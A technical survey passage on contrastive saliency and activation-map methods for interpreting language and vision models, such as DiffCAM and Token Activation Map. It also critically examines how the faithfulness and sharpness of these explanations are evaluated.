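A language model chooses its next word from tens of thousands of candidates. GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Yin and Neubig (2022) report in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* that an ordinary map usually gives the most weight to the last word, here "from". That word explains why the next one ends in "-ing", but "crying" and "walking" end that way too. Yin and Neubig take the gradient of the difference between two candidates' scores and multiply it by each input word's vector. They also use the length of this gradient alone, and a version that erases one word at a time. Contrasting "barking" with "crying" highlights "dog", while contrasting it with "walking" highlights "stop".

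For a systematic test, they used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, only one of which is grammatical. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", the word "teenagers" rules out "herself", so a good map should rank it high. They took the inverse of the rank of the first such word and averaged it over 12 sentence types:

| Method | GPT-2, plain | GPT-2, contrastive | GPT-Neo, plain | GPT-Neo, contrastive |
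|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Gradient times input | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Erasure | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

The contrast helps every time, but most of the gains are small, and random scores reach 0.58 and 0.59. When GPT-2 preferred the ungrammatical word, the contrastive maps were not clearly better. This may be due more to the test than to the maps, since a model that gets the grammar wrong may have ignored the word that grammar requires.

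Yin and Neubig also asked ten graduate students to predict which of two words GPT-2 would prefer. The students gave 4,000 answers, 800 for each type of explanation:

| Explanation | Plain | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 64.0% correct | 65.6% correct |
| Erasure | 63.1% correct | 64.6% correct |

Without any explanation, 61.4% of the answers were correct. The contrast added 13 correct answers in one case and 12 in the other. Yin and Neubig report these differences as significant in a model that allows for variation between people and word pairs. They would not be significant in a simple comparison, because the standard error of the difference is about 2.4 points. The students' opinions changed more than their accuracy. They called 64.9% of the contrastive erasure maps useful, compared with 46.5% of the plain ones.

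More recent work applies the contrast to language models' mistakes on standard benchmarks. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, look for the first wrong token in an answer and explain the gap between its logit and that of a better token. In one case, the user had forbidden commas and a small Qwen3 model wrote one anyway. The attribution map showed that the word "commas" in the instruction had not lowered the comma's logit relative to the better token's, whereas it did in a larger Qwen3 model.

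The main obstacle is finding a suitable pair of tokens. Tan and colleagues required that replacing the wrong token with the better one lead to a correct answer, and that the logit gap exceed 1. Only about 200 of 926 failures qualified, with rates from 17% on long agent tasks to 41% on mathematics. Among these, maps of the input revealed the cause of most instruction-following, coding and agent failures, in the researchers' own judgment. Many of the mathematical failures remained unexplained, even after they traced the contrast through the layers. In one, the model continued "$(1.0175)^{20} \approx 1.4$" with a 0 instead of a 1. The error lies in a calculation inside the network, so no word in the prompt accounts for it.

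## Contrasting with a group of examples or with other tokens

Finer-CAM and related methods subtract the score of a rival class, so they need a network with class scores and a way to pick the rival class. Two methods from 2025 need neither. DiffCAM contrasts one image with a group of other images, and Token Activation Map contrasts the map of one generated word with the maps of other words.

### DiffCAM

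In *DiffCAM* (2025), Li, Zhao and colleagues start with the example of an exam that students pass or fail based on their reading and writing scores, with writing counting for more. One student fails despite writing as well as the average student who passed. A gradient-based explanation attributes the failure to writing, because the result is most sensitive to that score. *DiffCAM* attributes it to reading, because that is where this student differs from those who passed.

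To apply this to an image, DiffCAM averages each channel of the last convolutional layer over all positions, which gives a vector $z$. It does the same for $n$ reference images, with vectors $r_1, \dots, r_n$ and mean $\mu$. It then looks for the direction $w$ along which the image lies far from the group's mean while the group itself stays close together. With $d = z - \mu$, this means maximizing

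$$J(w) = \frac{(w^\top d)^2}{w^\top S\, w}, \qquad S = \sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i - \mu)(r_i - \mu)^\top$$

The matrix $S$ is the scatter matrix, which records how widely the group spreads in each direction. Setting the gradient of $J$ to zero gives

$$S\,w = \frac{w^\top S\, w}{w^\top d}\; d$$

The fraction is a single number, and the length of $w$ does not affect $J$, so the solution is $w = S^{-1}d$. DiffCAM uses the entries of $w$ as the channel weights of an ordinary class activation map. This formula is Fisher's linear discriminant, which statisticians have long used to separate two groups, though in DiffCAM one of the groups is a single image.

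The invented cat photograph from the discussion of Grad-CAM shows what dividing by the scatter does. Its fur values are 2, 2, 8 and 0 at the ears, face, body and background, and its ear values are 2, 0, 0 and 0. Suppose the reference group consists of four dogs:

| | Fur | Pointed ears |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, averaged over positions | 3 | 0.5 |
| Four dogs, averaged over positions | 0, 1, 3, 4 | 0, 0.2, 0.2, 0 |
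| Mean of the dogs | 2 | 0.1 |
| Difference $d$ | 1 | 0.4 |
| Scatter | 10 | 0.04 |
| DiffCAM weight | 0.1 | 10 |

In this group fur and ears do not vary together, so $S^{-1}$ divides each feature's difference by that feature's scatter. With the plain differences as weights, the map would peak at the body, which would score 8 to the ears' 2.8. With DiffCAM's weights, the ears score 20.2 and the body 0.8. The cat has more fur than the average dog, but dogs vary so much in fur that this difference does little to distinguish it from them. Contrast-CAT does not correct for the spread of its references.

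The scatter matrix is hard to invert when the group is small. For ImageNet, Li, Zhao and colleagues use the average vectors of the 100 most similar classes as the reference group. If the scatter matrix also comes from those 100 vectors, it covers at most 99 of the 2,048 dimensions in ResNet-50 and has no inverse. They add a small multiple of the identity matrix, $\lambda I$, to make it invertible. But the method then divides by $\lambda$ alone in every direction the 100 averages don't cover, so these directions can dominate the weights even if individual images vary greatly along them. Li, Zhao and colleagues also suggest computing the inverse once from the training examples, which would reduce the problem.

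### DiffCAM's results

The main test used 500 ImageNet photographs, each with a single box around an object that fills less than half of the picture. Overlap is the area the map and the box share, divided by the area they cover together. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how well the map and the box agree across all thresholds. LayerCAM, the strongest competing method, weights each position by its own positive gradient instead of averaging the gradients.

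| Network | Measure | Grad-CAM | Score-CAM | LayerCAM | DiffCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Overlap | 0.528 | 0.511 | 0.535 | 0.534 |
| | AUPRC | 0.727 | 0.709 | 0.738 | 0.741 |
| Inception-v3 | Overlap | 0.524 | 0.564 | 0.583 | 0.583 |
| | AUPRC | 0.726 | 0.771 | 0.792 | 0.794 |

DiffCAM and LayerCAM effectively tied in a deletion test on 1,000 images that used the debiased filling of Rong and colleagues. Li, Zhao and colleagues call DiffCAM's faithfulness in this test "competitive" with the other methods.

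The gains are larger on chest X-rays, where the task is to find the diseased area. DiffCAM's AUPRC for pneumonia was 0.492, compared with 0.467 for Grad-CAM, the next best of seven methods. For collapsed lungs it was 0.093 against 0.076. Healthy chests may make a better reference group than 100 assorted classes because they resemble one another and the disease adds something to the normal picture.

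DiffCAM's formula contains no class score, so it also works for self-supervised networks, which learn from images without labels. Eshghi and colleagues therefore list it among the methods for foundation models. Li, Zhao and colleagues applied it to two of these networks, MoCo-v3 and DINO, and report that DINO's maps contain finer detail. They conclude that DiffCAM faithfully reflects what each network can do, but their only evidence is pictures. Without a measurement, readers cannot tell whether a difference between two sets of heatmaps comes from the networks or from the method.

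The lack of a class score is also a weakness when there is a decision to explain. If a cat wears a hat and none of the reference animals does, the hat gets a very large weight even if the classifier ignores hats. The map shows what is unusual about the image, which can be useful in itself. Li, Zhao and colleagues compared handwritten zeros that a network had misread, mostly as sixes, with ordinary zeros. The maps highlighted breaks in the loop and stray strokes, which are plausible causes of the errors.

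### CLIP Surgery, the forerunner

Earlier work on CLIP had already subtracted what many maps have in common. Without an added classifier, CLIP has no fixed classes, so its simplest map for "cat" is the cosine similarity between each image patch's vector and the text's vector. *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that these maps favour the background and contain bright spots in irrelevant places. An empty text produced much the same spots, so they cannot be evidence for any particular class.

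Their method, CLIP Surgery, has two parts. The first changes the network's attention layers, and the second, called feature surgery, subtracts a weighted average over all classes. If $m_t(i)$ is the similarity between patch $i$ and text $t$, the formulas for feature surgery reduce to

$$\hat m_t(i) = m_t(i) - \sum_u s_u\, m_u(i)$$

where the weights $s_u$ come from a softmax over the similarities between the whole image and each text. This has the same form as the gradient of a softmax probability. But Li, Wang and colleagues multiply the similarities by only 2 before the softmax, so a text that is 0.1 more similar to the image gets just 1.22 times the weight. In practice the method subtracts something close to the plain mean. Unlike in an ordinary ImageNet classifier, this mean is evidently not empty in CLIP, or the empty text would not have produced the same spots.

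On the Pascal Context photographs, the original maps scored 16.7 points lower on the object than on the background. Changing the attention layers put the object 31.2 points ahead, and the subtraction in feature surgery raised this lead to 34.3. Most of the improvement therefore came from the altered attention, which runs in a second path through the network without feed-forward layers. CLIP does not use this path when it matches images with texts. Feature surgery contributed more to a different task, naming all the objects in a picture, where it alone raised average precision from 47.1% to 52.6%.

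### Token Activation Map

Much of the same team then moved from classes to words. A multimodal language model reads an image and a prompt and writes its answer one token at a time. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, wanted a map for each token of the answer. They start with the vector $h_p$ that the last layer computes for image patch $p$, and multiply it by $u_t$, the row of the output layer that belongs to token $t$:

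$$M_t(p) = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_p \cdot u_t)$$

When the model Qwen2-VL-2B described a table setting, the raw map for "fork" also lit up the plate, which the model had mentioned earlier. Li, Wang and colleagues treat this as interference from the earlier word and remove it in three steps:

1. For each earlier token $k$, in the prompt or the answer, compute a relevance $r_k$, the positive part of the product of that token's last-layer vector and $u_t$. Set it to zero if the two tokens are identical.
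2. Average the earlier maps, weighted by relevance, to estimate the interference: $E_t = \sum_k r_k M_k \,/ \sum_k r_k$.
3. Subtract $s E_t$ from $M_t$, choosing $s$ so that the sum of the squared remainders is as small as possible.

Setting the derivative with respect to $s$ to zero gives

$$s = \frac{\sum_p M_t(p)\,E_t(p)}{\sum_p E_t(p)^2}$$

Suppose the raw map for "fork" has values 6, 3 and 1 at the fork, the plate and the tablecloth, and the interference map has values 0, 3 and 1. Then $s = (9 + 1)/(9 + 1) = 1$, and the remainder is 6, 0 and 0. The size of $s$ depends only on how much the two maps overlap. Since the relevances are divided by their sum, even a barely relevant word can cause a large subtraction if it is the most relevant one available.

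A filter then removes isolated spots. It sorts the nine values in each three-by-three window and averages them, giving the most weight to the median and less to values further from it in rank. How fast the weight falls depends on how much the values vary. If one value is 9 and the other eight are 0, the filter returns about 0.5, assuming the weights sum to one. A plain average would return 1, and a median filter would return 0. Finally, the method sets negative values to zero.

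### Where the overlap comes from

The raw map is computed from the vectors of the image patches, and in these models a token's vector cannot depend on anything that comes after it. This is hard to reconcile with the usual account of the interference. *Understanding How MLLMs Describe Artworks Using Token Activation Maps* (2026), which applies the method to paintings, attributes the interference to the hidden state that produces each word, because this state has absorbed every earlier word. But the raw map does not use that hidden state. Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2026) point out in *DEX-AR* that, as a result, the raw map for "cat" is the same both times in the sentence "A gray cat is sitting next to an orange cat". By the same reasoning, the raw map for "fork" would have highlighted the plate even if the model had never written "plate", so the overlap must come from patches whose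 vectors point towards both words. The earlier words affect the map only when the method subtracts their maps from it.

Another limitation is that the patches' last-layer vectors, like the word vectors in BERT's last layer, have no path to the answer, so changing them would not change the generated text. The map shows which words the patches themselves would predict. This may resemble the information the model took from the image in earlier layers, but the formula does not guarantee it. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026), a benchmark for visual reasoning, nevertheless describes the map as the image's direct contribution to a word, and treats a map for "car" that is dark everywhere as a sign that the model invented the car.

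### Token Activation Map's results

Li, Wang and colleagues measure plausibility, not faithfulness. For nouns, they compute the overlap between the map and the outline of the object. For function words such as "the" and "and", they compute the share of the image that stays dark, assuming that such words take nothing from the picture. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two. These are the results in percent for Qwen2-VL-2B on captions of everyday photographs:

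| Version | Nouns | Function words | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw map | 21.2 | 51.9 | 30.1 |
| Subtraction only | 22.4 | 69.0 | 33.8 |
| Filter only | 24.8 | 43.3 | 31.6 |
| Subtraction and filter | 27.4 | 68.4 | 39.1 |
| The same, with a plain mean of the earlier maps | 27.8 | 49.9 | 35.7 |
| Filter with CLIP's feature surgery | 18.5 | 48.7 | 26.8 |

For nouns, the filter alone gains 3.6 points and the subtraction alone gains 1.2. The subtraction mostly darkens the maps of function words, as expected, because it removes whatever the maps of other words also highlight. The relevance weights do not help locate objects, since a plain mean does slightly better for nouns.

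Li, Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in seven models from the LLaVA, InternVL and Qwen families, tested on three datasets. The combined score rose in all 21 combinations of model and dataset, by 2.1 to 11.2 points. The average gain per dataset was 1.6 to 5.0 points for nouns and 16.5 to 33.5 points for function words.

A check on the causal claim replaced each word's map with that of a random earlier word, and the noun score fell to 6.2%. This drop confirms that different words have different maps, but it would also happen if the subtraction removed nothing causal.

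The Token Activation Map paper rejected deletion tests because masking part of the image makes the model write a different text. Bousselham and colleagues avoid this by holding the text fixed and measuring how much less likely it becomes. On ImageNet with LLaVA-1.5, when the highest-ranked regions were removed first, their method, DEX-AR, scored 2.31 and Token Activation Map scored 1.82 (higher is better). When the lowest-ranked regions were removed first, DEX-AR scored 0.96 and Token Activation Map scored 1.03 (lower is better). DEX-AR uses gradients of the attention weights as the model writes each word, so it can give the two cats different maps.

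### Successors in 2026

*Listening makes Vision Clear for VLMs* (Chen, Tan and Shen, 2026) takes its maps from the words of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Its method, PV-TAM, takes the attention from a word such as "neck" to the image patches and subtracts the mean attention of two neighbouring markers that only delimit parts of the input. The markers have no meaning, so their attention should be structural. On photographs with labelled object parts, leaving out the subtraction lowered the share of the map's weight inside the correct part from 7.6% to 4.3%.

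Chen and colleagues also independently tested Token Activation Map on three Qwen models, using the last token of each answer. Its overlap with the correct part was 10.1%, 10.1% and 10.5%, compared with 7.8%, 8.6% and 8.8% for the raw map. But its peaks were further from the correct part than the raw map's in all three models. PV-TAM had better overlap than Token Activation Map in only one model, by 0.1 points.

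Some newer models write all the words of an answer in parallel and refine them step by step, so there are no earlier words to subtract. *Diffusion-CAM* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the interference from words that occur more than once. It assumes that people repeat only words like "a", because they write "two sheep" rather than repeating "sheep". It adds any values more than two standard deviations above the map's mean, then fits the scale by least squares with an upper limit. On its own, this step raised the overlap with objects from 20.1% to 24.1%, while a noise filter alone raised it to 25.9%.

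### What each method would wrongly remove

None of these methods observes directly which features are irrelevant. Each one uses a substitute, and each substitute fails on a different kind of input:

| Method | Treats as shared | Would wrongly remove |
|---|---|---|
| DiffCAM | Features that vary widely within the reference group | Ear shape, if the group mixes dogs with pointed and floppy ears |
| CLIP's feature surgery | The average map of all the texts | Evidence for "cat", if the list is full of words for cats |
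| Token Activation Map | Regions that earlier words also highlight | The dog, when the model calls it "the animal" later on |
| PV-TAM | Regions that the markers attend to | An object so prominent that the markers attend to it too |
| Diffusion-CAM | Maps of repeated words, and extreme values | A dog mentioned twice, or a small bright object |

For Token Activation Map, the error can depend on word order. Suppose the raw map for "man" is 4 at both the head and the torso, the raw map for "shirt" is 0 at the head and 4 at the torso, and no other word is relevant. In "a man in a shirt", the method subtracts half of the "man" map from the "shirt" map, which leaves −2 at the head and 2 at the torso, so the "shirt" map still highlights the torso. In "a shirt on a man", it subtracts the whole "shirt" map from the "man" map, which leaves 4 at the head and 0 at the torso, so the "man" map no longer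 highlights the torso.

Diffusion-CAM's rule for extreme values is risky for good maps that highlight only a few patches. If one patch out of 100 has the value 10 and the rest are 0, the mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation about 1, so the rule classifies the only highlighted patch as interference. Zuo and colleagues apply the rule only to maps with high variance or skew, but a sharp map of a small object meets that condition.

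## Measuring whether an explanation is sharp

Han and colleagues describe Contrast-CAT's maps as "clearer and more faithful", and Mersha and Kalita call its explanations sharper. "Sharp" could mean that a map puts its weight on few tokens, that it changes when the explained class changes, or that it picks out the tokens the model relied on. A map can have any of these properties without the others, so each needs its own measure. *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers* (2023) benchmarks compactness, class sensitivity and correctness separately for images. Its comparison with six other methods suggests that existing maps may not be sensitive enough to the class.

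### Concentration

To measure how far a map puts its weight on few tokens, divide the size of each score $s_i$ by the total, so that the results are shares that sum to one. The entropy of the shares is

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i \ln q_i, \qquad q_i = \frac{|s_i|}{\sum_j |s_j|}$$

It is 0 if one token has all the weight and $\ln n$ if all $n$ tokens have the same weight. The Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income, runs the other way. With the shares sorted from smallest to largest, it is

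$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (2i - n - 1)\, q_{(i)}$$

| Map | Entropy | Gini index |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.45 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 0 |

Raising $e$ to the entropy gives an effective number of tokens, which is 2.6 for the first map and 4 for the second. The maximum entropy, $\ln n$ for a text of $n$ tokens, grows with length, so entropies should be divided by it before they are compared across texts.

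Negative scores complicate both measures. Four of AttCAT's six totals for "i do not like this movie" are negative, meaning they count as evidence against the class. If these scores are included by magnitude, the entropy is 1.55, close to the maximum of 1.79. If only the positive scores are included, it is 0.33. A paper that reports entropy therefore needs to state how it handled negative scores.

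Han and colleagues report no measure of concentration. As evidence of sharpness, they show reviews in which they color only tokens that score above 0.5, which makes almost any map look sharp. Suppose a map gives "It is very slow." the scores 0.40, 0.45, 0.48, 1.00 and 0.45, the last for the full stop. Only "slow" gets a color, yet the entropy is 1.54 out of a possible 1.61, so the map is nearly flat. Rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1 would halve the entropy to 0.79 without adding any information about the model.

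Squaring has a similar effect. Squaring the scores in the map (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and rescaling them to sum to 1 lowers its entropy from 0.94 to 0.28. But squaring positive scores never changes their order, and a deletion test uses only the order. AOPC and LOdds therefore don't measure concentration, so Contrast-CAT's high AOPC can't show that its maps became more concentrated.

A map can also be too concentrated. The correct maps for Edin and colleagues' two small models have entropies of 1.28 and 0.80, so a method that produced an entropy of 0.80 for both would give the first model too concentrated a map. Some image papers use ADCC, which Eshghi and colleagues describe as a composite of confidence drop, coherence and complexity. An ADCC score could improve solely because the maps became simpler.

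The shared features that contrastive methods try to remove can themselves make a map more concentrated. In the two-feature example from the discussion of AttCAT, "It" has a large value of a feature that all reviews share, and "slow" carries the negative sentiment:

| Shared feature at "It" | Score of "It" | Score of "slow" | Entropy | Top word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.69 | It |
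| 50 | 15 | 1.3 | 0.28 | It |
| 5 or 50, after subtracting a well-matched reference | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.19 | slow |

Making the irrelevant feature ten times as large turns a flat map into a sharp one that highlights the wrong word. The massive activations that Sun, Chen and colleagues found at first tokens and full stops could do this in a real model, unless their gradients are small enough to offset their size. Subtracting these activations might then leave a flatter but more accurate map, and someone comparing the two heatmaps by eye would prefer the sharper, less accurate one.

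### Class distinctness

Qiang and colleagues argued that a token with a high score for the predicted class should have a low score for the others. They tested this with Kendall's rank correlation, and Han and colleagues adopted their test under the name "confidence". Take the two maps of one text, for the predicted class and for another class, and look at every pair of tokens. If $C$ pairs are in the same order in both maps and $D$ pairs are in the opposite order, then

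$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

The value is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for exactly reversed ones. Both teams average it over many texts and treat low values as good. Han and colleagues use the class that comes next in the dataset's numbering as the other class. Their results for BERT on the four review datasets are:

| Method | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Raw attention, rollout | 1.00 |
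| Partial LRP | 0.86–0.96 |
| Full LRP | 0.53–0.73 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.08–0.28 |
| TransAtt | 0.06–0.34 |
| CAT, AttCAT, TIS, Contrast-CAT | below 0.05 |
| Attention gradients, alone or times attention | below 0.05 |

The test detects methods that ignore the class, such as raw attention. It can't show that Contrast-CAT improved on its predecessors, because CAT, AttCAT and TIS also pass. On Llama-2, AttCAT's correlation reaches 0.104. CAT also uses no references, but its correlation stays below 0.05 on all five datasets. Contrast-CAT's stays below 0.05 on four and reaches 0.052 on AG News.

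The last row of the table, attention times its gradient, is more damaging to the test because this baseline's published ranking seems to be the wrong way round. Reversing the maps for both classes doesn't change which pairs agree or disagree, so $\tau$ is the same for a correct method and its reverse. A method that drew new random scores for each class would also pass, because its average correlation would be about zero.

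With two classes, a gradient method produces distinct maps almost automatically. The two probabilities sum to one, so their gradients are exact opposites. CAT and AttCAT multiply both gradients by the same activations, so explaining the other class's probability flips every sign and reverses the ranking. The same happens with logits if one is the negative of the other. In the two-feature example, CAT's scores for "positive" would be −1.5 for "It" and −1.3 for "slow". The correlation between the two maps is −1, the best possible result, even though CAT wrongly ranks "It" first for "negative".

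Contrast-CAT also changes the references when the class changes, so its maps are not exact opposites in this way. To explain "positive" for a negative review, it subtracts other negative reviews. This makes the maps' distinctness slightly less automatic, but the test is no harder to pass.

### Correlating token numbers instead of ranks

The calculation may also be wrong. Kendall's formula needs each token's score or rank in both maps. Han and colleagues instead describe correlating two arrays of token indices sorted by descending relevance, and Qiang and colleagues give nearly the same definition. Those indices are the tokens' positions in the sentence, so correlating the arrays compares positions instead of relevance ranks.

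Number the tokens of "It is very slow." from 0 to 4, with the full stop as 4. The order 3, 0, 4, 1, 2 then means "slow", "It", full stop, "is", "very". Its exact reverse is 2, 1, 4, 0, 3. Feeding these two lists to Kendall's formula as if they were scores gives eight agreeing pairs and two disagreeing ones:

| First order | Second order | Correct correlation | Correlation of the lists |
|---|---|---|---|
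| 3, 0, 4, 1, 2 | 2, 1, 4, 0, 3 | −1 | (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6 |
| 0, 4, 1, 2, 3 | 4, 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0.8 | (3 − 7)/10 = −0.4 |

The first pair of rankings is as different as possible, but the lists look similar. The second pair differs only in the order of the top two tokens, but the lists look opposed. Renumbering the tokens would change the last column without changing the explanations.

The published values suggest that the error is in the calculation, not just the wording. Qiang and colleagues report averages between 0.008 and 0.023 for AttCAT on the four review datasets. If the two maps are close to mirror images, as Eberle and colleagues' results for SST2 suggest, the correct correlation should be close to −1, but correlating the lists gives a value near zero. For an even number of tokens $n$ in random order, the expected correlation between a list and its reverse is $-1/(n-1)$, or −0.05 for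 20 tokens. Identical rankings score 1.00 under both calculations, so raw attention would fail with either one.

QQP fits this account less well. It also has two classes, but AttCAT's value there is 0.349 and CAT's is 0.373. For CAT on reviews, Qiang and colleagues report 0.056 to 0.107, while Han and colleagues report less than 0.05 for all four datasets. Both teams released code, and one line of it would show whether the function receives sorted token numbers or the scores themselves. Until someone confirms that it receives scores, only the values near 1.00 are safe to interpret.

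A corrected version should report negative values instead of "<0.05", because correlations of 0 and −1 mean different things. It would still need a second measure that involves the model, such as the relative confidence drop used for Finer-CAM.

### Documents joined from several classes

Researchers can test whether a map highlights the right evidence by building inputs in which they know roughly where the evidence is. In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) split test documents into sentences, shuffled the sentences, and joined them ten at a time. A trained network then classified each mixture. If it predicted "electronics", the explanation counted as a hit when the word with the highest score for that class came from a sentence in an electronics post.

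They ran the test on Yelp reviews, with two classes, and on posts from 20 internet newsgroups. For each dataset they trained five networks, four recurrent or partly recurrent ones and one convolutional one. The table gives the lowest and highest hit rates over the five:

| Method | Yelp | Newsgroups |
|---|---|---|
| Random word | 0.66–0.70 | 0.19–0.22 |
| Length of the gradient | 0.61–0.70 | 0.25–0.79 |
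| Gradient times input, for the logit | 0.77–0.88 | 0.59–0.89 |
| Gradient times input, for the probability | 0.79–0.95 | 0.59–0.81 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.85–0.94 | 0.78–0.89 |
| LIMSSE | 0.91–0.94 | 0.83–0.89 |

LIMSSE is a version of LIME that works with short stretches of text. The length of the gradient does no better than chance on Yelp. Poerner and colleagues attribute its weakness to the lack of a sign, without which it cannot tell evidence for a class from evidence against it. A mixture contains both kinds of evidence, so this test measures class distinctness and correctness together.

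The two rows for gradient times input also provide evidence about contrasting class scores, since a class's probability depends on the other classes' scores as well as its own. On Yelp, switching from the logit to the probability raised the hit rate in all five networks, by 0.02 to 0.09. On the newsgroups it never helped, and it lowered the convolutional network's rate from 0.89 to 0.81. Poerner and colleagues suggest that there is little need for a two-class network to keep its classes separate, so evidence for "positive" may work partly by lowering the "negative" logit. The two logits in the Yelp networks were evidently not exact opposites, or the switch would have changed nothing. The Yelp result is a small exception to the finding that contrasting scores hardly matters with two classes.

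Mixed documents avoid the broken sentences of the deletion test, though ten unrelated sentences in a row are also unlike anything in the training data. The ground truth is imperfect too, because a positive review can contain a negative sentence. Poerner and colleagues advise against taking the absolute hit rates too seriously but consider comparisons between methods valid. The test also scores only the top word. In one of their examples, two methods both score a hit, although one map looks "cleaner" because its weight falls on fewer tokens.

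A second test in the same paper leaves the text unmodified. A network reads a sentence up to the verb and predicts whether the verb will be singular or plural. In "the link provided by the editor above", the explanation should rank "link" highest, not "editor". Layer-wise relevance propagation ranked the subject highest in 86% to 91% of cases, depending on the network. LIMSSE, the best method on the mixtures, did so in only 62% to 67%, about the same as always choosing the last word before the verb. It samples stretches of at most six words, so it can't detect a longer connection. A method's success on sentiment words is therefore weak evidence of how it would do on grammar.

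Han and colleagues did not test Contrast-CAT on mixed documents. Such a test would take little work and would resolve the doubt about the attention-gradient baseline's sign. In the mixture "It is very slow. It is a whole lot of fun.", a correct map for "negative" peaks in the first sentence, while a map with the wrong sign peaks in the second. If the baseline's top word landed in sentences of the wrong class more often than a random word does, its sign would be wrong, and Contrast-CAT should be compared with the reversed version instead. The test involves no deletion, so it would also give Contrast-CAT's filter no direct advantage.

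### Planted words

Mixed documents reveal the right sentence but not the right word. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) sets out a protocol that does, by giving the model a reason of the researchers' choosing:

1. Choose a shortcut, such as a single word whose presence determines the label.
2. Add artificial examples to a real dataset by inserting the word into existing texts and setting their labels to match. Build a separate test set in which every text contains a shortcut.
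3. Train one model on the original data and another on the mixed data, and check that both do about equally well on the original test set.
4. Measure the second model's accuracy on the artificial test set, to confirm that it really relies on the shortcut.
5. Rank the tokens of these texts with each explanation method.
6. Count how often the planted words appear at the top.

The fourth step is essential because, if the model did not use the planted word, a map that did not highlight it would be correct. High accuracy on texts whose labels depend only on the shortcut shows that the model does use it. Zhou and Shah's experiments with inserted words used the same principle.

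Han and colleagues report no planted-word test either. A modified version could examine the central claim about Contrast-CAT, that subtraction removes features shared with other classes. AG News has four classes: world, sports, business and science. Plant the made-up word "zorp" in sports and business articles, and "blick" in sports and science articles:

| Class | "zorp" | "blick" |
|---|---|---|
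| Sports | Yes | Yes |
| Business | Yes | No |
| Science | No | Yes |
| World | No | No |

Neither word is enough to identify sports, so a model that relies on them must use both. With business articles as references, subtraction should remove "zorp" and leave "blick" ranked highest. With science articles, it should do the reverse. AttCAT uses no references, so its map would be the same in both cases. Planting the words at matching positions and at random ones would show how much comparing tokens by position hurts Contrast-CAT's results. The filter should be off for this test because it could select the maps that happen to do well.

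### Words that people mark

Explanations are also checked against the words that people consider important. This is convenient because annotators can mark any real text, but annotators don't know what the model relied on.

In Poerner and colleagues' newsgroup data, for example, the surname "Kolstad" appears 13 times, 11 of them in electronics posts. A network trained on this data will probably treat the name as a sign of electronics. Relevance propagation marked the name as evidence, but the human annotator did not. The explanation is therefore wrong by the annotator's list, even though it probably revealed a real flaw in the classifier.

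The same method can also score very differently under the two standards. For the LSTM, a recurrent network, gradient times input had a hit rate of 0.59 on the mixed newsgroup documents but only 0.14 on posts with human marks, where a random word scored 0.06. For the convolutional network, the rates were 0.89 and 0.79. The rates on human-marked posts are lower partly because a few marked words are harder to hit than whole sentences.

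Qiang and colleagues used a related measure for AttCAT on SQuAD, a dataset of questions whose answers are phrases in a given text. They counted how many words of the answer were among the 20 highest-scoring tokens. On the second version of the dataset, AttCAT found 1.65 on average for BERT, compared with 1.27 for raw attention and a possible maximum of 3.84. They take this as proof of more faithful explanations. However, highlighting the answer the model should output doesn't explain how the model found it. If the question is who won a game, the evidence might be the word "defeated" next to the winner's name, but a map that highlighted only "defeated" would score zero.

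Agreement with people is a reasonable goal if explanations are meant to be convincing or easy to read. It is poor evidence of faithfulness, as Basu and Chakraborty's result for e-SNLI also suggests.

### Untrained networks

Lee and Han checked Libra-CAM with random weights. *Using test-time augmentation to investigate explainable AI* (Hartog, Krüger and colleagues, 2024) includes a similar check of CAT and AttCAT, two of the eight explanation methods it uses to compare trained and untrained Transformers. The models read molecules written as strings of characters and predict whether a substance causes mutations. The study judges the explanations against structural alerts, which are molecular structures that chemists have listed as often causing mutations.

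AttCAT's maps had clearly lower entropy than CAT's, so by that measure they were sharper. But AttCAT and a method based on attention gradients put the smallest share of their weight on the structural alerts. For both CAT and AttCAT, the entropy and the weight on the alerts were about the same whether or not the model was trained. Hartog and colleagues suspect that the maps reflect how the molecule is split into tokens more than anything the model has learned.

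However, their entropy depends on how much weight the atoms hold in total, as well as how evenly it is spread among them. They divided the scores by the total for the whole string, including special tokens, but then calculated the entropy over the atoms alone. Suppose a molecule has ten atoms with equal scores. The formula gives 3.1 bits if the atoms hold 90% of the weight and 0.7 bits if they hold 10%, although the map is equally flat across the atoms in both cases. AttCAT may therefore have both low entropy and low weight on the alerts because most of its weight lies on tokens that are not atoms, such as the markers at the start and end of the string. Attention is often concentrated on such tokens, which would explain why AttCAT is affected and CAT is not.

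The comparison with untrained models is also limited because two sets of maps can have the same average entropy and still highlight different atoms. Similar averages therefore don't prove that training made no difference to the individual maps. Hartog and colleagues also wrote their own versions of CAT and AttCAT, and they warn that the results may depend on these implementations. Their results are a reason to run a proper randomization check on AttCAT and its successor, comparing the trained and randomized models' maps of each text token by token.

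For Contrast-CAT, such a check requires deciding which references to use. An untrained two-class model usually gives every text a probability near 0.5, so no training text would fall below the limit of 0.001 and the library would be empty. The simplest solution is to keep the texts that the trained model selected and recompute their activations with the random weights. The filter should again be off, because it would select whichever of the random model's maps happen to pass a deletion test.
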